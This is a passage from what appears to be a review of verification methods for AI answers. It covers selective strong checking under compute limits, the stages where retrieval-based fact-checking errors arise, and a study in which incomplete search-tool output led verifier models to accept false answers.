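|---|---|---|
| Strong check at every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Limit of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Limit of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Limit of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a limit of 5%, the system got about 80% of the benefit of strong checks with 39% of the checks. The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the low-compute scores were less decisive. Strong checks on every answer gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks per problem, while the selective system gave 60% with 2.

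These results apply more to expert review than to web search, because the method treats the strong check as the truth. Kiyani and colleagues also note that their limits hold only on average over all cases, since the decision depends on the weaker check's score and not on the question's topic.

### Errors that another search can't correct

All these systems look for more evidence when they are unsure. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tests how often missing evidence causes the errors. It follows the evidence for 293 claims through four stages: finding passages, deciding whether to search again, giving a verdict, and running a program that may overrule the verdict. The main tests used one small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

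The researchers first gave the fact-checker small collections that contained little besides the relevant evidence, then full ones, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. For claims that had reference evidence, the table shows where the errors arose when the fact-checker searched only once.

| Source of the error | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
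| Evidence in the collection but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence found but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| System failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict with complete evidence | 56 | 20 |

(For real-world claims in the full collections, "complete" means only that the judge saw some passage from every page the annotators had cited, so a few of the 20 may have lacked the decisive sentence.)

With the small collections, the fact-checker answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly true or false, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15, often because it required an explicit statement where human annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it did not accept that a film described as science fiction is not a horror film. If such doubt triggered a search, the search would find nothing new and the judge would still be unsure.

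In the other 18 cases, the program replaced the judge's definite verdict with an abstention. One rule gave extra scrutiny to claims that report what someone said, but it flagged "35% of revenue goes to states" because it parsed "states" as a verb. A developer who looked only at the final answers would have attributed the abstentions to the judge's caution.

With the full collections, accuracy after a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, leaving more for another search to find. In one version, the model decided whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, what to look for. This version used more than twice as many model calls as a single search, and its accuracy ranged from 2 points lower to 3 points higher. In a later run with more stable software settings, it gained one to four points. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven calls per claim. On 714 new claims, it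 got 54.2% right, compared with 55.7% for a single search.

Differences of a few points mean little here, because the model sometimes gave a different verdict when given an identical request. In one repeat, the verdict changed for 20 of the 293 claims.

The full collections also made the judge too decisive. Of the 65 claims labelled as having insufficient evidence in Wikipedia, it got 14 right, down from 49 with the small collections. The small collections often held nothing about the subject of such a claim. The full ones supplied relevant pages, and the judge then usually called the claim true or false. The researchers didn't check whether some of these verdicts were justified. But the result fits earlier findings that almost any retrieved text makes a model less uncertain, and it suggests a judge may stop searching because it has found something on the subject, even if the question is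 still open.

### Tool output that leaves something out

A judge can also misread a search because the tool describes its results badly. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 at a time, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". That output would give a judge no reason to doubt a claim that the archive held only 20 documents from that year.

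Jeffries wrote 40 false answers like this one, ten for each of four kinds of defect, and gave each to three verifier models. Each model checked the answer twice, once with the tool's misleading output and once with a version that fully described the same result. The table shows how often the models accepted the false answers.

| What the tool output left out | Misleading output | Full output |
|---|---|---|
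| That it had searched only part of a text | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That there were more results | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which of two numbering systems an ID belonged to | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

Changing only the wording reversed all 90 verdicts for the first three defects. These cases come from one archive, and Jeffries chose them because the missing detail made the answer false, so they don't show how common the problem is. But an audit of two well-known open-source agent systems found similar defects in both.

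Asking verifiers whether an answer was correct, instead of whether it was supported, didn't help without the missing facts. In a further test with 46 false answers that AI agents had actually written, verifiers that saw only the tool output accepted 96% as supported and 98% as correct. With the missing facts added, they still accepted 61% as supported. They rejected every answer only when they had those facts and were asked about correctness.

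Jeffries didn't measure the verifiers' confidence, but an uncertainty threshold applied after the search would probably miss most of these errors, because the judge has no visible reason for doubt. The fix belongs in the tool, whose output can show how much it searched, how many results it left out and which values are estimates. For the archive, that meant replacing "Found 20 document(s)" with a line identifying these as the first 20 of 4,772.
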